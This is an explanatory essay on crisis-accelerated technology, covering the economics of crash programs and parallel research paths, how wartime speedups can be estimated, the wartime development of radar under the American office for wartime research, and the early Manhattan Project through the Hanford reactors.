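# Technologies accelerated by war and crisis

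## What it means for a crisis to speed up a technology

Wars and epidemics have sometimes brought technologies into use years before peacetime work would probably have done so. The best-known cases date from the Second World War, when Allied programs took radar, penicillin and nuclear fission out of the laboratory and into military use, and from 2020, when drug companies and governments produced vaccines against COVID-19 within a year. Economists call such work crisis innovation. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) defines a crisis as "an immediate, extreme threat to human life, prosperity, or freedom".

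The shock can be a disease or a military threat, such as enemy bombers or the fear that an enemy is building a new weapon. It can also be the loss of a supply, as when Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia in 1942 cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. A rival's success can have a similar effect. The first Soviet satellite, launched in 1957, caused no deaths and fits the definition above only loosely, but it prompted a great deal of American spending.

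In a crisis, delay usually does more harm than waste. Gross and Sampat describe the losses as asymmetric, meaning that a government may lose the war if it spends too little on research but loses only some money if it spends too much. Governments typically respond with a crash program, in which they accept waste and high costs to reach a set goal as early as possible.

### Which stages a crisis can shorten

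A technology passes through roughly five stages. Scientists discover an effect; someone demonstrates that a device or drug based on it can work; engineers develop a design that others can make and rely on; factories produce it; and people use it in quantity. Solar power shows how unevenly the time can fall. Physicists established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s, and Bell Laboratories built its silicon solar cell in 1954, as Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, recount. A year later Bell had a solar module powering telephone lines in Georgia, but commercial solar plants feeding an electricity grid took 37 years from the 1954 cell. (The stages also blur. Engineers go on doing research on a product long after it reaches the market.)

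A crisis does little to speed up the first stage. There is rarely time to wait for new science, so a crash program relies on the science and engineering already available when the crisis begins. James Conant, who helped run the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the American agency for civilian war research from 1941, wrote afterwards that it had to work with "the basic knowledge at hand". But the agency could link the later stages. Conant thought its basic problem was to connect laboratory, pilot plant, factory and battlefront, and *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) quotes this passage as the core of the wartime approach.

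The later stages also account for most of the time. In an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, the writer Brian Potter asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each of 166 major inventions first became possible. Of the 60 made after 1900, three quarters appeared no more than ten years after the date when Claude estimated they would have been straightforward to invent. These figures are, as Potter says, an AI's best guess. By comparison, Gross, Hanna and colleagues found a median of 32 years from invention to widespread use. If both numbers are even roughly right, a crisis that sped up only the invention itself would usually gain a decade at best, while one that sped up the later stages could gain much more.

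Crises can also delay a technology. Allied bombing destroyed the early programmable computers that Konrad Zuse had built in Germany, and his work stopped for years. Crooked Timber's *war and technological progress* (2015) uses this example to argue that people who credit war with progress overlook what it prevented. Crash programs also take engineers and laboratories away from other projects, which then have to wait.

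### A difference from a date nobody observed

The speedup is the time between when a technology arrived and when it would probably have arrived without the crisis. Only the first date is on record. A fast program can produce a small speedup. If it finishes in three years what industry would have finished in four, it has saved one year. Lindner points out in *Evaluating the Economic Impacts of Accelerated R&D* that, for any kind of research project, the likeliest alternative is often that someone else does equivalent work later. The project's whole effect is then to bring the benefits forward.

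Expert forecasts are one kind of evidence for when a technology would have arrived without a crisis. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) collected forecasts from 28 vaccine specialists in June and July 2020. Their median best guess was that a vaccine would be available to the general public in September or October 2021. American states had opened vaccination to all adults by April 2021, about five months earlier. But the specialists already knew about the crash effort, with three vaccines in the last phase of testing, so the gap measures how far the program beat informed expectations of it. It is almost no help in estimating when a vaccine would have arrived without the program. Forecasts can also be wrong. In the 2020 survey *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23.2% of the doctors expected that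 no useful vaccine would ever come.

A second kind of evidence is how long similar technologies took in calm times. Gross, Hanna and colleagues timed 13 of them from the first laboratory test to "widespread commercialisation", which they set at 20% of the peak number in use (for power plants, 20% of peak capacity). The times ranged from 20 years for the flat-screen LCD television to 69 for the car. The median was 27 years for consumer and other end-use products and 43 for ways of generating electricity, so the choice of comparison group alone can change an estimated speedup by 16 years. *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine* gives an average of more than ten years for vaccines, and five for the Ebola vaccine, which was itself a hurried project. COVID-19 vaccines took roughly one year, which implies a speedup of nine years or more compared with the average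 vaccine and four compared with the Ebola vaccine.

The third kind is the date when other countries developed the same technology. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany invented the jet engine independently, one of many cases of multiple invention in another Potter essay, excerpted by (Roughly) Daily (2025). If two countries develop the same device a few years apart without copying, neither country's program can have been indispensable, and the later date gives a rough limit on how much time the faster program gained.

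Independent inventions are a limited guide to when a technology would have arrived without a crisis. Ogburn and Thomas listed nearly 150 simultaneous inventions in 1922, but Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists prove only that simultaneous invention happens. Studies that count all the papers in a field find that two teams reach the same result in perhaps 2–3% of cases. If that were also the yearly chance of someone else picking up an abandoned idea, probably nobody would publish it within twenty years. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, the two camps drifted toward different topics. Clancy does conclude that duplication is relatively common for ideas whose importance people can see in advance, and most technologies that governments pursue in a crisis are of that sort. But the rival is often in the same war and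 running its own crash program, or it has spies, or it has heard that the technology is possible, so the crisis affects its date too.

None of the three methods gives a single reliable number, so most speedups are best given as a range of years. Agreement between the methods matters more than precision in any one of them.

### Buying time with parallel paths

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) lists ways to finish a research project sooner. A manager can put more talented people on it, with diminishing returns; overlap steps normally done in sequence; or pursue several rival solutions at once, so that the project finishes when the first one succeeds. The last strategy is called parallel paths.

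Suppose a problem has five possible solutions, each with an independent 40% chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one works is about 92%. In general, the chance of at least one success is 1 − qᴺ, where q is the chance that a single approach fails and N is the number of approaches. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, applies this formula to ten approaches with a 20% chance each and gets 89%. Trying the ten one after another instead of all at once would give the same 89% chance and cost less than half as much on average, because work could stop at the first success, but it could take ten times as long.

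Pursuing several routes in parallel helps even when every route is certain to work and only the timing is in doubt. If each route takes between two and six years, with every duration equally likely, one route takes four years on average. With five routes, the first finishes after an average of 2.7 years (2 + 4/6), because five random points divide the four-year span into six parts of equal average length, and the earliest point lies one part in. This takes about 13 route-years of work instead of four, assuming the others stop when the first one finishes. Five more routes would lower the average only to 2.4 years.

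The first calculation assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently, an assumption Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, consider unsatisfactory. Suppose all five routes rest on one scientific premise that has an even chance of being true, and each route has an 80% chance of working if it is. Each route alone still has a 40% chance, but the chance that at least one works falls from 92% to about 50%, and adding more routes that share the premise cannot raise it above 50%. Funding routes that rest on different premises therefore matters more than funding many routes, which is one reason the atomic bomb program's rival methods of making its explosive are such a famous example.

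The standard analysis comes from Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel paths where the technical advance is large, the best route is unclear, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. A paper of 1961 added an example with numbers, which Scherer retells. The air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which tests show whether the design is a good one (40% likely) or a poor one. A good design needs another 20 months and $50 million to finish. A poor one needs 50 months and $100 million. The air force finishes a good design if it has one and a poor one if it does not. Nelson's assumptions give these averages:

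| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Months to completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 58.0 | $90 million |
| 2 | 64% | 50.8 | $88 million |
| 3 | 78% | 46.5 | $91 million |
| 5 | 92% | 42.3 | $104 million |
| 10 | 99% | 40.2 | $150 million |

The second prototype saves seven months and $2 million. Further prototypes save more time but raise the total cost. Nelson supposed that the air force would pay $1 million to save a month, which makes three prototypes the best number. In a crisis a month is worth far more, so the best number rises.

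Scherer points out that Nelson left out the slower option of building up to three prototypes one at a time, moving to the next only if the last was poor. This takes 65.7 months on average and costs $80.4 million, less than any row of the table, and may well be the sensible choice in calm times. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, told Scherer's circle in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Finishing sooner does save on overheads, but beyond a certain pace further haste raises the total cost, and crash programs usually run well beyond that pace.

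The bottom row of the table shows a different kind of limit. More prototypes cannot bring the total below 40 months, because building and testing a prototype takes 20 months, and finishing the chosen design, which has to come afterward, takes another 20. A serial bottleneck is a step that must wait for another and that more money does little to shorten. A medical trial that has to watch its patients for six months is also a serial bottleneck, because doubling its budget does not shorten the six months.

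### Buying time with overlapping stages

The other main method is to start a stage before the previous one has finished. Three two-year stages take six years in sequence, but four if each begins when the one before it is half done.

Overlapping the stages saves two years but risks wasted work. If the first stage fails, the year already spent on the second is wasted. Even if the first stage succeeds, designers who started early may have to redo work they based on wrong guesses about its findings. Business researchers treat this as an ordinary management problem. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) addressed it in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, after gathering data on time and cost for 29 new products. Roemer, Ahmadi and Wang (2000) note in *Time-Cost Trade-offs in Overlapped Product Development* that overlapping usually requires extra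 resources.

Crash programs push the method further than a company normally would. The extreme form is production at risk, which means making a product in quantity, or building the factory for it, before anyone knows whether it works. Combining this with parallel paths is expensive. A government that builds a factory for each of five candidates, each with a 40% chance of success, should expect three of the factories to be useless unless they can switch to another product. In return, it has a 92% chance that at least one candidate will work and have a factory ready when its tests succeed. Gross and Sampat observe that the prevailing economic models of innovation do not address when to build such capacity, how much to build, or for how many candidates, so the historical cases are most of the available evidence.

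### Remembered successes and three dates

Those cases are a biased sample. Suppose ten governments each back a single route with a 40% chance of success. About four will get their technology. A historian who writes up only those four will conclude that crash programs work, and may credit habits the four governments shared without checking whether the other six had them too. This selection problem is serious here because successes such as the atomic bomb are famous, while failed programs tend to be cancelled quietly. At the end of their 2021 paper, Gross and Sampat list as an open question whether there are examples of failed crisis innovation programs and what they could teach.

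The benchmark for normal times has a similar flaw, but it biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Gross, Hanna and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that had succeeded commercially. Their median of 32 years therefore excludes anything that industry never managed to deliver in normal times, so comparisons with it may understate what a crisis achieved.

Three dates make cases comparable: the first demonstration that the technology can work, the start of the full-scale program, and the first use at scale. The first two dates give the length of the wait before the program, and the last two give the length of the program itself. A long wait followed by a short program suggests that the technology had lacked money or urgency more than science. If the program began almost immediately after the first demonstration, the speedup is harder to estimate because there is hardly any record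 of how fast the work was going without the crisis.

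## Radar and the American office for wartime research, 1935–1945

Radar, short for radio detection and ranging, locates distant objects by sending radio waves and timing the echoes. The waves travel 328 yards in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so an echo after one microsecond comes from an object 164 yards away. Engineers in several countries had working sets before war broke out in September 1939. Over the next six years, British and American laboratories turned a bulky instrument for spotting bombers into equipment that fit inside an aircraft and could find submarines or aim bombs through cloud.

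### Radio detection before the war

Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that solid objects reflect radio waves, and in 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device for detecting ships in fog. In 1922 two US Navy researchers, A. Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, noticed that a steamer on the Potomac distorted their radio signals. They suggested that a line of destroyers could use the effect to detect an enemy ship passing between them. The Naval Research Laboratory detected an airplane by similar means in 1930.

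These early methods used a continuous signal, which could reveal an object but not its distance. Measuring distance required short pulses, spaced so that each echo could return before the next pulse went out. Two American physicists had used pulses in 1925 to measure the height of the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects radio waves, and the method soon became standard in ionospheric research. According to *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of OSRD, researchers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany almost simultaneously thought of aiming such pulses at ships and aircraft. Eight countries developed radar independently between 1934 and 1939.

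Britain developed radar because it feared German bombers. By the end of 1934 the Air Ministry had concluded that lookouts and listening devices could not give enough warning of fast aircraft. Arnold Wilkins, a physicist at the Radio Research Station, calculated for his superior, Robert Watson-Watt, that an aircraft should reflect enough of a radio signal for a receiver to pick it up. They tested the idea near Daventry in February 1935 with a BBC transmitter and an improvised receiver, and detected a bomber up to eight miles away. In December the ministry decided to build five stations on the east coast, and in August 1937 it approved fifteen more. This network, Chain Home, had a range of about 100 miles, and from Easter 1939 its operators kept watch day and night.

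The US Navy started earlier than Britain but moved more slowly. Young proposed using pulses in 1933, and the Navy's laboratory tried them in December 1934. The laboratory received $100,000 for radar in 1935 and tested a set at sea in April 1937, and the Navy installed the first six production sets on ships in 1940. Britain went from a crude trial to a coastal warning network in about four years, while the Navy took more than five to equip half a dozen ships. No enemy bombers could reach the American coast, so the difference suggests that the threat of bombing sped up Britain's work by perhaps a year or two and led to a much larger installation. The comparison is loose, since a set that has to fit on a warship is harder to build than one with tall masts on land.

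Britain also learned to use the information radar provided. By the summer of 1940 the Royal Air Force had a system for passing radar reports to the controllers who directed its fighters. A U.S. Army radar set detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but nobody acted on the warning.

### Short waves and the magnetron

Chain Home worked on wavelengths of roughly 5 to 15 meters, which ruled out a narrow beam. The angular width of a radar beam is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna:

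θ ≈ λ / D

Here θ is in radians, and one radian is about 57 degrees. A dish one meter across is small enough for a large aircraft. At a wavelength of 1.5 meters, which Britain's early airborne sets used, the formula gives that dish a beam width of 1.5 radians, or 86 degrees. At 10 centimeters, it gives 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, so the beam is about one mile wide at a distance of ten miles. A 1.5-meter set would need an antenna 15 meters wide for an equally narrow beam.

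A narrow beam gives a more accurate direction and can separate two ships or aircraft that are close together. It also picks up fewer stray echoes from the ground and the sea and is harder for an enemy to jam. By 1940 engineers knew these advantages, but they had no way to produce strong pulses at the short wavelengths a small antenna needs to form a narrow beam. Because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, doubling a set's range takes 16 times the transmitter power.

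At the University of Birmingham, Mark Oliphant had assigned two physicists, John Randall and Harry Boot, to find a more powerful source of short-wavelength radio waves. The klystron, a tube from Stanford University, worked at short wavelengths but was too weak. In February 1940 Randall and Boot ran their cavity magnetron and got about 400 watts at a wavelength of just under 10 centimeters. Within months, engineers in British industry had a version that produced around 10 kilowatts in short pulses.

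The cavity magnetron is a copper block with a large central hole and several smaller holes, the cavities, around it. Slots connect the cavities to the center. A heated rod in the middle gives off electrons, and a magnet bends their paths so that they sweep past the slots. This sets up electrical oscillations in the cavities, much as blowing across the mouth of a bottle makes the air inside hum. The size of the cavities determines the wavelength, and the solid copper carries away the heat, so the tube can handle far more power than a glass one.

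Others had built such tubes before Randall and Boot. Albert Hull of General Electric had invented a simpler magnetron around 1920. In Leningrad, N. F. Alekseev and D. D. Malyarov built a cavity version in 1936–37 that produced about 300 watts at 9 centimeters, and published the design in 1940. A Japanese group working with the naval engineer Yoji Ito had a 10-centimeter tube of about 500 watts by 1939. The cavity magnetron would therefore have existed without the British war effort.

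Baxter credits the Japanese with originality in magnetrons but puts their radar research three or four years behind the Allies' by 1945. The Japanese army and navy distrusted civilian scientists, gave them small individual grants and told them little. The two services built incompatible systems for identifying friendly aircraft, so each could mistake the other's planes for the enemy's. Germany started the war with excellent sets, but its leaders expected a short one, and Hitler halted basic radar research from 1940 to 1942. All these countries were at war, so urgency alone cannot explain why the Allies pulled ahead.

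### From one tube to an industry

Britain lacked the factories to make magnetrons in large numbers, as the American Physical Society notes. In the autumn of 1940 Henry Tizard, a scientist who advised the British government on air defense, led a mission to share military secrets with the still-neutral United States. WETA's *The Tizard Mission* (2015) describes the metal deed box that crossed the Atlantic with most of the party. The box held a magnetron and plans for rockets, gunsights and submarine detectors.

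On the last weekend of September, two members of the mission showed the magnetron tube to American microwave specialists at the private laboratory of Alfred Loomis, a New York lawyer and amateur physicist. A group from MIT had spent the summer there working on microwave detection but had got stuck because it had no sufficiently powerful tube. Baxter called the magnetron part of "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores", and it was valuable because the Americans already had nearly everything else they needed.

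The British urged the Americans to concentrate on microwaves and to gather the work in one large laboratory. On October 18 a committee under Loomis agreed and adopted three projects: a radar for night fighters, a set to aim antiaircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system. MIT became the host because it was close to the sea and an airport and already had nearly 20 people working on microwaves. The new Radiation Laboratory (the name was meant to mislead) opened on November 10. The National Academies put its first budget at $455,000 and its staff at about 20 physicists on December 1.

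By January 4, 1941, a radar set on an MIT roof was picking up echoes from the Boston skyline. It did not detect an aircraft until February 7, when it tracked a small plane out to two and a half miles. In March, a set aboard a bomber detected other aircraft at five miles. By then the Allies were more worried about German submarines than German night raids, so the MIT laboratory tried the same equipment over water and soon detected a surfaced submarine three miles away.

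The American forces had no microwave radar sets in use at the end of 1941. The laboratory at MIT had built its first working radar in eight weeks, but more than a year later it was still turning prototypes into products. It originally planned to build a rough working model and hand it to a manufacturer, but this seldom worked because few companies had made anything like it. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) explains that companies needed detailed specifications, special test equipment and small practice orders before they could take on large ones. Companies therefore sent engineers to MIT to help build the prototypes, and the laboratory's scientists went to the factories with their designs.

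The laboratory's own model shop built small batches of radar sets by hand for the most urgent requests. Between August and December 1942, for example, the British received fourteen of these sets for aircraft hunting submarines. The laboratory and its shop directly supplied $25 million worth of equipment, less than 1% of all the radar the American forces bought, but these sets reached the front while the factories were still preparing for production.

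Radar sets designed by MIT's Radiation Laboratory reached volume production in 1943. By June, manufacturers had delivered nearly 6,000 of them, and the services had another 22,000 on order. The laboratory's staff had grown from 450 to more than 1,700 during 1942 and reached nearly 4,000 by 1945. MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts the Radiation Laboratory's monthly costs at that point at nearly $4 million. Its scientists produced more than 100 kinds of radar and, by the American Institute of Physics' estimate, designed almost half the sets used in the war. By July 1945, American forces had received about $3 billion worth of radar from all sources.

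*Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes radar as moving fairly sequentially from development to testing and manufacture, whereas the stages of the uranium and penicillin programs overlapped more. The laboratory did overlap successive generations of equipment, and began developing 3-centimeter radar when 10-centimeter sets were just going into production. With the same one-meter dish, the shorter wavelength narrowed the beam to less than 2 degrees, enough to show bomber crews a recognizable map of a coastline or a city.

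### How OSRD paid for research

The MIT Radiation Laboratory could open six weeks after the Americans saw the magnetron because an agency to pay for it already existed. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed the National Defense Research Committee to President Roosevelt on June 12, 1940, as German armies overran France, and Roosevelt approved it on June 27. It had eight members: Bush, four other scientists, the commissioner of patents, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. A year later, before the United States entered the war in December 1941, the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) absorbed the committee. Bush ran OSRD, which also had a medical committee and a mandate that covered development as well as research.

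The committee had no laboratories and decided to pay universities and companies to do the work rather than build its own. Before then, the federal government had funded little outside research except in agriculture. In the summer of 1940 the committee's members asked 725 colleges and universities what staff and equipment they had, and used the replies as a directory for the rest of the war.

OSRD largely invented the research contract. A contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem by whatever method it chose and to report by a certain date. In effect, the agency paid for research effort and did not require a finished device. Contracts typically ran for about six months, and it was informally understood that good work would bring a renewal. The committee could review a proposal within a week, and work could then begin under a letter of intent. The Radiation Laboratory had been running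 for three months before anyone signed its contract.

OSRD wanted its contractors neither to profit nor to lose money, so it added a payment for overhead such as buildings, heating and clerks. The rate was at first 50% of labor costs for universities and 100% for companies. A review after the war found that about half of the large contractors it examined had received too much and a tenth too little. In a crisis, overpaying somewhat was probably better than spending months on negotiation.

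The committee's first contracts let the government decide who would own the patents on any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best people at cost, often in fields where they had spent years of their own money, and could have ended up unable to use the results. The committee gave way and offered new terms, which gave a company the first right to patent what it invented and the government a free license for military use. It kept the old terms where the government had supplied much of the equipment and staff, including at the Radiation Laboratory.

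Military officers helped to choose the problems. The Army and Navy handed over lists of research projects in June 1940, and liaison officers followed individual projects from then on. From August 1942 a joint committee on radar imagined future operations, such as a landing in North Africa, and worked out what radar the troops would need. The laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, took the conclusions back to MIT. Relations with the military were sometimes difficult. Liaison officers often moved to other posts just as they had learned the work, the Naval Research Laboratory saw the civilian researchers as competitors, and the Army's Ordnance Department did not much want their help with tanks.

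Scientists also went to the front. Military testers had sometimes misused new devices or drawn the wrong conclusions from trials, so OSRD began sending its own people with the equipment. It created an Office of Field Service for this in 1943, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. The Radiation Laboratory opened a branch in England that year and later a base in Paris. Its staff trained operators, repaired faults and helped officers devise tactics, sometimes under fire.

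OSRD's spending rose from $6.2 million in its first year to $39.6 million in the second and $142.5 million in the third, and eventually totaled more than $536 million. Its radar division received $141 million, roughly a quarter of the total. Purchases of radar equipment cost about 21 times as much as the division's research. The ratio of purchases to all radar research is lower, because the Army, the Navy and private companies also did radar research, but production clearly took most of the money.

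People were the scarcer resource. By October 1941 OSRD's work already involved 78% of the country's leading physicists. In the spring of 1944 the draft authorities in Massachusetts planned to call up at least fifty of the laboratory's radar experts. They relented after MIT's president, Karl Compton, protested that on one high-priority project 17 of the 19 researchers were under 26, and that there were probably not another dozen people in the world who could do the job. Another group of engineers, who had been developing television for CBS, spent the war learning to jam enemy radar.

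Baxter was OSRD's official historian, and much of the other evidence also comes from people who ran the agency. Gross and Sampat warn that such accounts may serve their writers' policy aims. The dates and sums are more reliable than the praise of the agency's work.

### What the war created and what it hurried

The basic method of radar was known by 1939. War and the fear of war sped up its adoption and the development of the magnetron, which others had already invented. The many microwave systems are closer to a creation of the war. Their components relied on known physics, but only the military wanted thousands of sets at almost any price.

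The wartime laboratories also produced things for which there had been little or no demand. Jamming equipment is the clearest example, since it is useful only against an enemy with radar. Loran, the navigation system from the 1940 list, had obvious peacetime uses because it let a ship or aircraft find its position by comparing the arrival times of pulses from pairs of shore stations. Loomis proposed it in October 1940, and regular service began two years later. Airlines and shipping companies might well have paid for something similar eventually, but hardly so soon.

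The three dates differ for the two generations of radar:

| | First demonstration | Start of full-scale program | First use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-wave radar, Britain | February 1935 | December 1935 | Easter 1939 |
| Microwave radar, United States | February 1940 (the British magnetron) | November 1940 | First half of 1943 |

In both cases the program began within a year of the demonstration, so the speedup is hard to estimate. If the Soviet tube counts as the first demonstration of microwave power, the American program began about three years after it.

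A reasonable estimate, based on two rough comparisons, is that the war sped up the first microwave radar sets by one to four years. Military planners before the war assumed that a new weapon took at least four years from first idea to quantity production, and the Americans took about three years starting from the British magnetron. That suggests a gain of only a year, but the planners had deliberate weapons programs in mind, and microwave radar might not have had one in peacetime. Japan had an early magnetron but still lagged by three or four years, which suggests a larger gain from a well-organized effort, though American industry was much stronger than Japan's and would probably have moved faster even in peacetime. Building sets by the thousand would probably have taken much longer without the war, because so few civilian customers needed them.

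## The atomic bomb, 1938–1949

An atomic bomb gets its energy from nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found the first evidence of fission in December 1938. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August, less than seven years after the discovery. For almost half of that time, the American effort consisted of small research grants.

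Hahn and Strassmann had bombarded uranium with neutrons, particles that carry no electric charge, and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Early in 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, and that the pieces weighed slightly less than the whole because some of the mass had turned into energy. Fission also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If every fission causes two more, about 80 doublings are enough to split all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb each doubling takes around a hundred-millionth of a second.

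### Two years of small grants

Physicists saw the military possibilities at once. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the US Navy and arranged for officers to meet his colleague Enrico Fermi, but the Navy asked only to be kept informed. That October President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein, which the refugee physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, and appointed a committee on uranium. The military had provided no money until then, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. It made its first transfer, of $6,000, in February 1940.

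Vannevar Bush's new research committee took over the uranium work in June 1940 and spent almost as cautiously. Its first uranium contract gave Columbia $40,000. By November 1941 it had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000, while MIT's radar laboratory had a budget of several million. These figures come from Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history that the physicist Henry Smyth wrote in 1945. According to Gross and Sampat, at least two of the committee's members questioned even this spending. They thought uranium might one day power a submarine, but not for many years, and that radar and other urgent projects needed the same physicists.

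The doubts were reasonable, because most American work on uranium aimed at producing power. Only one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. A chain reaction in ordinary uranium therefore needs a material to slow the neutrons, since slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. Such a reaction develops too slowly to make a powerful bomb. Arthur Compton's May 1941 review for Bush, *Report of the Uranium Committee*, listed radioactive poisons first among the military uses, ship engines second and bombs third.

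Physicists in Britain had already found a more direct route to a bomb. In early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, considered a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, in which fast neutrons could sustain the reaction. Neutrons escape through the lump's surface but cause fissions throughout its volume, so a bigger lump loses a smaller share of them. Above the critical mass, the reaction grows explosively. Their estimate of this mass, about a kilogram, was much too low, but their reasoning was sound and showed that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry.

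A British government committee code-named MAUD spent a year checking the idea. Its members began "with more skepticism than belief", as they wrote in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *MAUD Committee Report* (1941). They concluded that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant costing about £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month, and the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

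Bush learned of these conclusions in the summer of 1941. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits the British report with helping the American effort begin to progress, because it contained specific plans for a bomb. Roosevelt agreed to a larger program in October. A month later, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that "all possible effort" might produce bombs in three or four years. Bush's deputy, James Conant, announced the "all out" program to the uranium researchers on December 6, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

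By the time the United States entered the war, Europe had been fighting for more than two years, and Americans had worried about a German bomb for most of that time. The British calculation gave them a reason to spend heavily on a bomb of their own. American entry into the war added to the urgency but did not cause that decision.

### Two explosives and five ways to make them

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are hard to separate chemically because they behave almost identically. Their weights differ by little more than 1%, and every separation method has to exploit that difference.

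The alternative was plutonium, an element that chemists in California had identified early in 1941. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes plutonium-239 over several days, which splits as readily as uranium-235. A nuclear reactor, which the scientists called a pile, could make plutonium from ordinary uranium, and chemists could then separate the two because they are different elements. But nobody had yet built a working reactor.

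In May 1942 Conant counted five methods that seemed about equally likely to succeed:

| Method | Product | How it works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Uranium-235 | Spinning uranium gas drives the heavier atoms outward | No full-scale plant |
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium-235 | Uranium gas leaks through tiny holes, the lighter molecules slightly faster | Plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
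| Electromagnetic | Uranium-235 | A magnet bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply | Plant at Oak Ridge |
| Graphite reactor | Plutonium | Graphite slows the neutrons | Plant at Hanford, Washington |
| Heavy-water reactor | Plutonium | Water containing heavy hydrogen slows the neutrons | No full-scale plant |

Gaseous diffusion shows why these plants had to be so large. Molecules of the uranium gas weigh 349 or 352 atomic mass units, depending on the isotope. Their average speed is inversely proportional to the square root of their weight, so one pass through a barrier can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most √(352/349), or 1.0043. Going from 0.7% uranium-235 to 90% requires raising that ratio by a factor of nearly 1,300, which takes roughly 1,700 passes even if every barrier is perfect. The December 1942 design had 4,600 units.

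Bringing all five methods into production would have cost an estimated $500 million. According to the Smyth Report, Conant thought the right amount to spend depended on whether the bomb would decide the war or only add to the existing weapons. If it would be decisive, he saw virtually no limit to what the country should spend. But nobody knew how powerful it would be. He also feared that dropping any one method might cause a serious delay. Roosevelt approved an expanded program on June 17, 1942. The Army created its Manhattan District in August to build the plants, and in September put General Leslie Groves in charge of its share of the work.

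Bush had hoped to narrow the program to one or two methods within six months. The *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (National Security Archive, 1942), which he sent to the government's leaders in December, said it still seemed unsafe to pursue fewer than three. Work on the centrifuge had shrunk to limited research. Heavy water remained a fallback for a while, but the Army never built a production plant based on it.

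The same report includes a ranking by a panel of industrial engineers, who gave gaseous diffusion the best overall chance and thought reactors might produce fissile material soonest. They considered the electromagnetic method impractical unless each unit's output rose about fivefold, because a kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 units. But the electromagnetic plant was the first to make uranium-235 in quantity, and for nearly a year it was the only one running. Gaseous diffusion lacked a usable barrier until 1944. If Bush and Groves had kept only the engineers' first choice, the uranium bomb would almost certainly not have been ready before the war ended.

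The Manhattan Project may still have dropped the wrong method of enriching uranium. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* calls Groves's choice of diffusion over the centrifuge a huge mistake, but it is too confident in contending that six more months would "without question" have solved the centrifuge's problems. Engineers in the Soviet Union, with help from German and Austrian prisoners, began work on centrifuges after the war and were still perfecting them in the 1950s. Centrifuges eventually replaced gaseous diffusion, but that doesn't show they would have been ready by 1945.

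### Factories ahead of the research

On December 2, 1942, Fermi's group at the University of Chicago started the world's first reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium in a court under the football stands. It proved that a controlled chain reaction was possible, but its power was too low to make useful amounts of plutonium. A reactor makes very roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. The Chicago reactor first ran at half a watt and later at 200 watts, according to the Smyth Report. At 200 watts it would have made about 0.07 grams a year. At that rate, making enough for a bomb, around five kilograms, would have taken 70,000 years, the figure Gross and Sampat cite.

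Each of the three reactors that the chemical company DuPont built at Hanford had a design power of 250 megawatts, more than a million times that of the first experimental reactor in Chicago. Normally, a pilot plant of intermediate size would have come first. DuPont built a one-megawatt reactor at Oak Ridge, but it was air-cooled, and the engineers had meanwhile changed the Hanford design to water cooling. The physicist Henry Smyth compared this to designing the generators of the Grand Coulee Dam from experience with a small generator of a quite different type. In September 1943, the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943) still provided for changes to the plant as more research data came in.

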